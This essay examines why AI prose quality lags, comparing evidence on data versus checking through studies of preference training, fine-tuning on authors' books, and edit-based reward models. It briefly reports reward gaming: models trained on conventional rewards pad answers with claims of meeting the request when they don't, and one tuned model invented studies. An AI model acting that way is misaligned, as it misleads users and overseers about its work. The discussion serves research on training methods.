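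Developers may use bad checks because prose quality is a low priority, not because good checks are impossible. But checking against expert criteria would still be slow, as the half-hour judgments in *Art or Artifice?* show. Sun's explanation and the verification thesis can both be true if better checks are possible but developers find them too expensive to use at scale.

Her point about real-life experience explains less of the trend. A lack of experience may well limit reporting and memoir, where a writer needs to have seen something. But GPT-5.2 had no less life experience than GPT-4.5, so this lack can't explain a decline. It also doesn't explain Lambert's complaint well, because a textbook on established methods mostly organizes knowledge already in the training data.

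Lambert doubts that developers simply ignore writing. He thinks it is difficult and lacks good training data aimed at the problem, which is closer to the data account. He also credits RLVR, which has no equivalent for prose, with greatly reducing the errors that used to build up in long pieces of mathematics and code. GPT-5.5 Pro could find small typos throughout his manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, but models couldn't keep revisiting the parts of a chapter to make them fit together. This fits the idea that models learn best where checking is easy, since a typo is easier to check than a chapter's organization. But a chapter is also longer than a sentence, which gives a model more chances to go wrong.

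The way people use models adds to the problem. When Lambert asked for a great poem about a goldfish, the model made a minimal plan and wrote it straight out. He thinks heavy prompting, more time and feedback from other models would improve the result, though not transform it. The same model may therefore be able to write better than ordinary users' complaints suggest.

Money is another explanation. In 2025, Lambert argued that writing isn't a lucrative market and that no developer would give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. His example was GPT-4.5, which had apparently received only light post-training and wrote slightly better than other models. OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and too expensive to run. A company's products can therefore get worse at writing even when its researchers still know how to build a model that writes better. The withdrawal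 is weak evidence about whether prose is hard to check, since users had already noticed that GPT-4.5 wrote better.

Competing goals could make AI prose worse even if a company cared about writing. Preference training balances style against helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims. Suppose usefulness counts for 90% of a reward and style for 10%. A change that raises usefulness by 1 point and lowers style by 5 will raise the total by 0.4, so training will favour it. Lambert gives several reasons these goals conflict. Most users want to take in an answer quickly, while good writing can require patience. Companies train models to stay neutral on sensitive topics, while good essayists have opinions. And the workers who judge the answers are often paid per item, so they have a reason to spend less time on a richer answer.

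Altman's account of GPT-5.2 involves both priorities and competing goals. He said that OpenAI has "limited bandwidth" and sometimes neglects one thing while it focuses on another, which by itself shows a choice of priorities. He said the company had good reason to concentrate on coding and reasoning, but he didn't say that writing was too hard to judge.

A defender of the thesis could plausibly reply that coding was the better investment because its results are easy to check, so the same effort produced more improvement. But coding also brings in revenue, and OpenAI might have made the same choice even if prose had been just as easy to check.

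Neglect alone doesn't explain the decline either. If OpenAI had left the writing as it was, GPT-5.2 would have written about as well as GPT-4.5. Something must have made the prose worse, such as a different underlying model or training for other goals. The decline also counts against one defence of the verification thesis, that training on mathematics and code improves writing too. Any such improvement in GPT-5.2 was too small to prevent the decline.

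OpenAI could test which explanation is right by putting as much effort into prose as it put into coding. Rapid improvement in blind comparisons would suggest that the company's priorities had held prose back, while slow improvement would support the thesis. Arena's November leaderboard can't show whether the company has kept Altman's promise. No OpenAI model was in the top six for creative writing, but a lower-ranked model could still write better than GPT-4.5.

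### Does post-training narrow a model's prose?

Preference training can also make prose more uniform. The reward for training summarizers, given earlier, is r − λ × log(p_new / p_supervised). A model maximizes this reward by multiplying the original probability of each text by e^(r/λ), then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model begins stories with a plain sentence half the time and an ornate one the other half, and 60% of readers prefer the plain one. As calculated earlier, that majority gives the plain opening a score about 0.41 higher. With λ = 0.1, the fully trained model would use the plain opening about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of readers prefer it. Lambert similarly says that tuning models for an average user suppresses their quirks.

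*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, February 2026) looked for this narrowing in 28 open models, using stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. For each sentence in a story, a model read everything before it and wrote its own next sentence of the same length. Sui then calculated each sentence's surprisal under the model, which is the average of −log(p) over the sentence's tokens. The table shows the surprisal of the author's sentences divided by that of the model's for some *New Yorker* results. A dash means the comparison had no such version.

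| Model | Base version | After instruction tuning | Reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | – |
| OLMo-3-32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

For every base model, the author's sentences were about twice as surprising as the model's own. Instruction tuning significantly widened this gap in 18 of 22 comparisons, and the reasoning versions also had wider gaps than their base models. Post-training doesn't have to widen the gap, as the Llama and Mistral results show.

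These ratios exaggerate the difference between people and models. Each model scored its own writing, so human writing looked more surprising partly because it was less familiar to the model. Suppose two writers end a sentence with either "lake" or "sea". One chooses "lake" 90% of the time and the other chooses "sea" 90% of the time, so they are equally predictable. But if we measure surprise using the first writer's probabilities, the second writer's choices are on average more than six times as surprising as the first's.

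Sui checked this by having Llama-3.1-8B score sentences written by four other instruction-tuned models. The ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16, so authors' sentences were still slightly more surprising than those of every model.

A measure of dependence on context held up better. According to the independent scorer, the preceding story made each token of a *New Yorker* author's next sentence about 3.7 times as probable on average, compared with 5.6 to 6.9 times for the models' sentences. Models therefore seem to follow the direction a story has taken more closely than professional authors do. When the models scored themselves, this gap was about 25% larger for amateur fiction than for essays or news. The gap may be part of what readers mean when they call AI fiction predictable.

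Even without the comparison with people, there is evidence that post-training narrows a model's output. The surprisal that the models assigned to their own sentences also fell significantly in 18 of the 22 comparisons, which means that they spread probability over fewer likely continuations. Sui partly attributes this narrowing to the penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the formula above, though, a larger penalty preserves more of the original variety, and the reward removes it.

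Whether narrowing makes prose worse is much less clear. Sui estimated quality with a reward model trained on expert preferences, without new human ratings. The rank correlation between surprisal and quality was 0.07 for human authors' sentences and 0.11 for models' sentences. With correlations this weak, the more surprising of two continuations would get the higher quality score only about 53% of the time. The correlation is consistent across models but small, although Sui calls it strong in the paper's conclusion.

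Making a model less predictable can also damage its stories, since random words are surprising but don't serve a purpose the way a good author's surprises do. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports trying this with one model, but too many stories came out broken for a clean comparison at an acceptable level of quality.

Sui's results are only weak evidence of change over time. OLMo-3-32B had the same gap as OLMo-2-32B before instruction tuning but a much wider one after it, and the 7-billion-parameter versions changed in the same direction. This would fit Lambert's impression that inspiring prose is getting worse. But the results cover only one family of open models, scored by the models themselves, and may not apply to the much larger commercial models that most people use.

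Narrowing also happens in tasks that are easy to check. As described earlier, RLVR concentrates models on fewer solutions in mathematics, but this does little harm to a user who needs one correct proof, even if many other users get the same one. Narrowing matters more in prose because readers see so much of it. An article with a neat list of three in the opening paragraph may be good, but someone who has read fifty such articles this month will be tired of the pattern. AI prose could therefore seem to be getting worse even while each new model wins blind comparisons of single texts. To detect this, judges would have to read a set of texts by each model and say which set they would rather go on reading.

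## Changing the data or the check: experiments on prose

Comparing commercial models can't show whether data or checking limits AI prose, because companies change both from one model to the next, along with model size and their own priorities. Experiments can separate the two better. Researchers can give a model better prose to imitate without scoring its output, or they can add a score and keep the training data the same.

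### Training on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) changed the data. They gave the same assignments to 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each assignment described the content in detail and asked for up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson.

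In the prompting condition, the models received the writers' instructions and some example passages. In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers first trained ChatGPT on a single author's complete works, separately for 30 of the authors. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order, without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 writers, who judged only each other's work, and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgments in total.

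The paper reports odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it was. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds in its favour are p/(1 − p), and the odds in favour of the human excerpt are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The table's percentages for fine-tuning are the paper's own estimates, and those for prompting come from the formula.

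| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: chose AI | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: chose AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference, though only narrowly on quality, at 58% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%). The effect on style was larger, as one would expect when a model is trained on the work of the author it imitates.

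General readers slightly preferred AI prose even before fine-tuning. They hardly agreed with each other about quality. Their kappa for prompted excerpts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, which suggests that their judgments largely reflected personal taste or noise. A company that trained its models on such readers' choices would have little reason to remove the habits that bothered the writers.

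Those habits seem to have largely disappeared with fine-tuning. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With prompting, the more confidently Pangram identified an excerpt as AI-written, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. Stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that link, so most of it came from something else.

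The improvement was fairly consistent across authors. With both groups of readers combined, 28 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half of their comparisons on quality, 21 by a statistically significant margin. Training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost $81 for the median author, not counting any payment to the author or the work of turning short excerpts into a publishable book. At the paper's prices, $81 pays for about 3 million tokens of training, and the full range of costs implies between 1 and 11 million. Models trained on more text didn't do noticeably better.

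A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reports results from the same 28-writer, 50-author design with 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons when the AI was only prompted, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases. The expert margins are wider than those in the table, perhaps because the paper counts the majority verdict on each pair, which would exaggerate a lead. Because the companion paper shares so much of the design, it is probably not an independent confirmation.

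It does give the judges' reasons. Lay judges mostly praised flow, organization and clarity, and often said that an excerpt was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and how a sentence's structure served its meaning. Many of the 21 writers interviewed said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. That is troubling for the experts but less so for the experiment, because the comparisons were blind and didn't depend on anyone recognizing AI.

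### Why this favours the data account

The model learned by predicting the authors' text, and nobody scored its drafts during this training, so the improvement can't have come from a new check. The data account explains the improvement as the effect of better examples of the right kind. The choice of examples apparently mattered, because their quantity made little difference within the range tested.

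Fine-tuning may have taught the model little that was new and mainly made it draw on prose from its earlier training, much as five example summaries were enough to make an untuned GPT-3 summarize the news well. Companies have trained language models on huge collections of books, which probably include at least half of the 50 authors.

Fine-tuning may also have reversed some of the effects of post-training. If preference training had made the model's answers blander and more orderly, training on almost any human prose might partly undo that. A defender of the verification thesis could use this explanation, because the blandness would have come from an unreliable check. One could test the explanation by fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same amount of competent but undistinguished fiction. If trained writers liked the results equally well, the authors' excellence had little to do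 with the improvement.

The experiment also didn't test whether models can organize a long narrative. A 100,000-word novel is more than 200 times as long as the longest excerpt, and the assignments specified the content, so the models didn't have to plan a plot or keep it consistent. Lambert's complaints about AI-written chapters concern this kind of organization. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the models of the time couldn't write long narratives by themselves, though they expect this to change.

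The human writers were also at a disadvantage because they had to imitate someone else's voice, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. Even a talented novelist may not be good at imitation. The model beat skilled writers at short imitations with set content, but it might not beat them at writing their own stories. Readers didn't compare its excerpts with the authors' own prose, so the experiment gives no reason to think that it surpassed the Nobel laureates and other prizewinners whose books it trained on.

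Finally, people had already selected the training books. Editors accepted them, critics reviewed them and prize juries rewarded their authors, all of which is slow and expensive checking. The verification thesis would turn into the data account if its defenders credited the improvement to this checking, just as it would if they counted next-token prediction as verification. Selecting books also differs in practice from scoring drafts, because any number of models can learn from a book that juries judged once, whereas a reward has to score every new draft.

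### How to turn judgments of prose into a reward

To change the check instead of the data, developers need a program that can score texts no person has read. They can build one from edits, comparisons or rubrics, all of which start with human judgments.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) pairs AI-written paragraphs with versions improved by experts, so the better text in each pair is already known. Because the two versions share most of their content, the differences between them point to particular faults. If a reader instead chooses between two separate drafts, the drafts may differ in dozens of ways, and both may be bad. The study used 1,282 edited pairs, with paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version.

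They trained several reward models on 1,000 of the pairs. Some learned to pick the edited version, and were shown every pair in both orders so that they couldn't rely on position. Others learned to predict the scores. In the smaller models, a network converts a paragraph into a long list of numbers that represents its wording and content, and a final layer converts the list into a score between 1 and 10. Training reduces the squared difference between this score and the recorded one, so an error of three points has a penalty of 9, while an error of one point has a penalty of 1.

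The researchers then trained an editing model on the experts' changes. It finds weak passages in a draft, suggests replacements and combines them into a revised paragraph. It produces several revisions this way, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n sampling, as in the summarization experiments, applied to edits. The reward only selects among finished texts, so the writing model doesn't learn from it.

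Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, went further and trained a model on pairwise judgments by another language model. Their method has four steps:

1. They began with about 30,000 pairs of written answers for which they had a recorded preference. An existing reward model rescored the pairs, and they kept about 10,000 in which the preferred answer scored well and had a clear lead.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. For each pair it wrote some principles of good writing, a critique and two scores from 0 to 10. It favoured whichever answer came first about 60% of the time, so the researchers kept only the 500 pairs on which it agreed with the recorded preference in both orders. A 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B-Base, learned to imitate these critiques.
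3. Reinforcement learning then improved this model as a judge. It earned 1 for giving the preferred answer a higher score and −1 for giving it a lower one. A lead of less than two points earned proportionally less, so a lead of half a point was worth 0.25.
4. A second copy of Qwen3-32B-Base wrote a group of answers to each prompt. A program picked one at random as a reference, and the judge compared the others with it. Answers that beat the reference received 1 and became more likely, while the rest received −1 and became less likely.

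In the last step, the reference is chosen at random from the model's own latest answers, so the standard rises as the model improves. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the third best becomes the reference. If the judge ranks them correctly, two answers receive 1 and five receive −1. If the worst becomes the reference, all seven others receive 1, but these advantages balance out over many random choices.

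Jia and colleagues describe this as bridging the gap between writing and verifiable rewards. That fits the training of the judge, because a program can compare the judge's choice with the recorded preference, but not the training of the writer, because nobody has recorded which of its new answers is best. The writer still learns from a prediction of what people would prefer, as in ordinary preference training, although the prediction now comes with a written critique. The filtering in the first step could also cause problems, because it removed the closest pairs, and two answers by the same model to the same prompt will often be close.

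With a rubric, an expert gives each criterion a weight w, an LLM judge decides whether a draft meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a rubric for a eulogy gives 3 points for a specific memory, 2 for sentences that are easy to read aloud and 1 for staying under 500 words. A short, smooth draft with no memory in it earns 3 of the 6 points. So does a long, awkward draft with a wonderful story about the dead woman's allotment. The family would probably choose the second draft and shorten it, but both would receive the same reward in training. Different weights would fix this case but might cause problems in others.

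Rubrics work better for writing whose purpose is easy to state, such as the legal documents on which Harvey trained its model, than for fiction. Spangher, Huang and colleagues found that written criteria miss much of what ordinary readers like in a story, so even a judge that applied a carefully written rubric perfectly would miss it.

All three methods depend on what the scoring model responds to. Some evidence suggests that LLM judges respond to more than fancy words. In Moëll's test with damaged literary passages, simplifying the vocabulary lowered DeepSeek R1's score by an average of only 0.4 points out of 10, while simplifying the sentence structure lowered it by 2.8 and making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3. That would be encouraging for a developer who wanted to reward voice, but a judge that can detect damage to Virginia Woolf's prose may be much less reliable at comparing two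 ordinary drafts.

### Gains that people confirmed

Over-optimization can raise the reward without improving the prose, so the results that matter most are those where people compared the texts.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, nine experienced writers compared AI-written texts in fiction, non-fiction and marketing. They preferred the text that the reward model scored higher 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. All the texts were AI-written, so the model must have learned more than how to tell human writing from AI writing. It might have learned only that from its training data, in which every winning text contained a person's edits.

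Sixty-six per cent is a moderate success, but the method needed few judgments. OpenAI used about 50 times as many comparisons to improve its summaries. An edit takes more skill and effort than a comparison, but it gives the model a better text to learn from as well as a preference. The edits therefore improved both the check and the data. The editing model learned from experts' rewritten passages, so the quality of the final paragraphs doesn't depend only on the reward.

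Other results depend on automatic scores. One benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing quality, mostly by experts, tests how well models judge writing rather than how well they write. The best reward model from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* agreed with these judgments 74% of the time, while general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and o1 did little better than guessing.

*Writing-Zero*, by Jia and colleagues, reports that scores from an evaluation reward model rose steadily during training, and that the trained model was less prone to over-optimization than one trained on a conventional reward. The paper describes how models trained on conventional rewards learn to add long explanations of how well an answer meets the request, even when it doesn't. An improved judge may well detect this. But rising scores from one reward model can't rule out errors it shares with the judge used in training.

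*LLM Review* changed the check without any training. Three copies of a model, each playing a different kind of writer, drafted science fiction stories of about 300 words, criticized each other's drafts and revised their own. To keep the stories from becoming alike, no copy saw the others' revisions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average score GPT-4o gave over five criteria was 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.54 for a single draft. Nine students also rated stories, but only those from the new method, so their ratings can't confirm the improvement.

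### Models built to fix AI prose

Some developers are building models specifically for writing. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (August 2026) reviewed one from a new laboratory that considers the sameness of AI prose a training problem. The reviewer complains that AI writing repeats the same few moves until readers stop taking in the content, and thinks that progress on writing at the major companies has stalled. The reviewer found the new model's prose less predictable but "not necessarily any better".

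This is one reviewer's opinion of one model, but it is consistent with Sui's finding that surprising sentences were only very slightly better than predictable ones. A developer can measure predictability automatically and train a model to reduce it. This should help a great deal if readers dislike AI prose mainly because every article sounds the same, but it won't add substance if they dislike it because the articles contain little.

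A developer who writes under the name Rosmine also blames training. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, Rosmine (2026) first fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 in the usual way on 185,000 web texts, such as articles and blog posts. The models' output was still easy to tell from the human texts. At a common setting for randomness, 53% of the generated texts contained three sentences in a row that began with the same word, compared with 17% of the human ones. More randomness reduced the repetition but made stray Chinese or Korean characters much more common.

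Rosmine's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning works on one text at a time. A model can learn to predict each article reasonably well and still use the same opening in far too many of its own. To detect this, one has to compare whole collections of text. One of Rosmine's measures does so by converting each text into a list of numbers and calculating how similar the texts are:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

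Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if the two collections have the same distribution. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 among human texts, 0.8 among the model's more uniform texts, and 0.65 between the two groups. MMD² is 0.6 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.1. The measure would reflect how alike the model's texts are even if each one were acceptable on its own.

Distribution Fine Tuning, Rosmine's proprietary method, trains a model to match the human collection as a whole. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it reduced the MMD score to 0.018, from the 0.037 achieved by the best setting of ordinary fine-tuning. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, chose the model's text over the human one 40% of the time, up from about 25%. It still preferred the human texts, even though they were ordinary web articles, a much easier standard than prizewinning fiction. About 8% of the new model's texts contained non-English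 characters, compared with 0.1% of the human texts.

Rosmine sells the method as a service, so an independent comparison by human readers would be valuable. If the results hold up, they make it harder to choose between the two accounts. The training got more out of the same human examples without new judgments of quality, apparently by using information about the collection that ordinary fine-tuning misses. Comparing a model's output with a collection of human texts is easy, but it checks resemblance, so a model that matched average web articles perfectly would also match their average quality.

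Human examples can teach variety too. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* describes how researchers at the image-generation company Midjourney trained language models on more than 100,000 pairs of prompts and stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wanted variety in both plot and style, and found that four different stories per prompt were enough for a clear improvement. Several people's answers to the same prompt can show a model that there are many good ways to respond, which a single reward for the best answer can't do.

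Removing particular habits is easier than improving prose, and it can make the prose worse. In *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, Kannike (2026) used 161 answers to train a small model to avoid long dashes, lists of three and similar mannerisms. A program's weighted count of these mannerisms fell from 121 to 12.5 per thousand words, within the usual human range. An intermediate version had an even lower count, 9.9, but it invented studies and wrote opinion pieces without opinions. It also constantly joined sentences with ", which", a habit the program didn't count. Kannike fixed these faults by adding a second filter that tested whether an answer followed the prompt. The released model writes plainly, and he admits that its voice is almost flat.

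### How the experiments compare

The table lists the experiments that reported measured results for the texts themselves. It omits the Midjourney work and Every's review because they don't provide comparable figures.

| What changed | Texts | Who judged | Result | Compared with its human examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on one author's books | Excerpts of up to 450 words | 28 trained writers | Chose AI over human imitators: 27% with prompting, 58% after training | No comparison with the authors themselves |
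| Selection by a reward built from expert edits | Short AI-written texts | 9 experienced writers | Preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time | Compared only with other AI texts |
| Training on pairwise LLM judgments | Creative and other writing | A reward model | Scores rose steadily | No blind comparison by readers |
| Critiques between drafts | Stories of about 300 words | GPT-4o | Average score rose from 3.54 to 4.00 out of 5 | No comparison with human stories |
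| Training to match a collection of texts | Articles and blog posts | GPT-5.4-mini | Chose AI over human texts: 25% before, 40% after | Still below the human texts |

The Bradley-Terry formula puts the two expert-judged results on the same scale. Going from 27% to 58% against the same human writers is a gain of about 1.3 points on that scale, which implies that trained writers would choose a fine-tuned excerpt over a prompted one about 79% of the time. A preference of 66% corresponds to about 0.7 points, so changing the data had roughly twice the effect of changing the check.

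That ratio is only rough. The fine-tuned excerpts covered 30 authors and one company's model, while the prompted ones covered 50 authors and three models. The 66% is how often experts agreed with the reward, which isn't quite the same as the improvement over a first draft. Fine-tuning also changed the model itself, by training it on millions of tokens, whereas the reward was only used to choose between a few revisions. A model trained on the same reward might have improved more, or it might have learned to exploit the reward's mistakes.

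The success of fine-tuning is compatible with the verification thesis if the thesis is about the ceiling on performance. Imitating excellent authors should bring a model closer to them, and the experiment doesn't show that the model surpassed them. The result is harder to reconcile with a popular use of the thesis, which is to argue that AI prose is weak because prose is hard to check. Experts clearly disliked the prompted models' prose, and about $80 of training on existing books turned that into a slight preference. The prompted models evidently hadn't reached the limit of what human examples could do for them. A thesis about the ceiling predicts slow progress only near that limit, so poor prose from an ordinary model doesn't support it.

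The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may write better with prompting alone. But the same objection applies to any claim of stagnation based on a company's standard product. Anyone making that claim would first have to show that better use of existing prose no longer helps.

The reward built from edits supports the verification thesis in that better judgment led to better text. But 1,282 edited pairs were enough to produce a reward that experts agreed with two thirds of the time, which counts against the idea that prose is too difficult to check for training to improve it. A more informative test would measure how much the texts improve as experts edit two, ten or a hundred times as many paragraphs. If each further gain required many times more editing, as the work on reward optimization suggests, the expense of expert judgment would limit progress in prose even though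 the first gain took little editing.

Every's verdict on the new laboratory's model fits the thesis fairly well, because the model apparently improved more clearly on sameness, which is easier to measure than quality. Kannike's intermediate version is a small but clearer example of the same problem. Neither example shows what would happen if the check tracked quality.

None of these experiments refutes the ceiling reading, because none shows a model surpassing its human examples. It would be clearly refuted if a model were trained only on an author's published books and expert readers consistently preferred its chapters to new ones by the same author. The thesis would be supported equally strongly if fine-tuning left the model below the author's level and adding a reliable reward then took it past that level.

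One experiment with four copies of the same model could test both possibilities. One copy would train on ordinary fiction, one on the authors' books, and the other two on the same texts with a reward added. The readers shouldn't be the people whose judgments were used to build the reward. If unpublished stories by the authors were added as a fifth set, the reading would cost about as much as in the earlier test of five model generations. Persuading the authors to take part might be harder than paying the readers.
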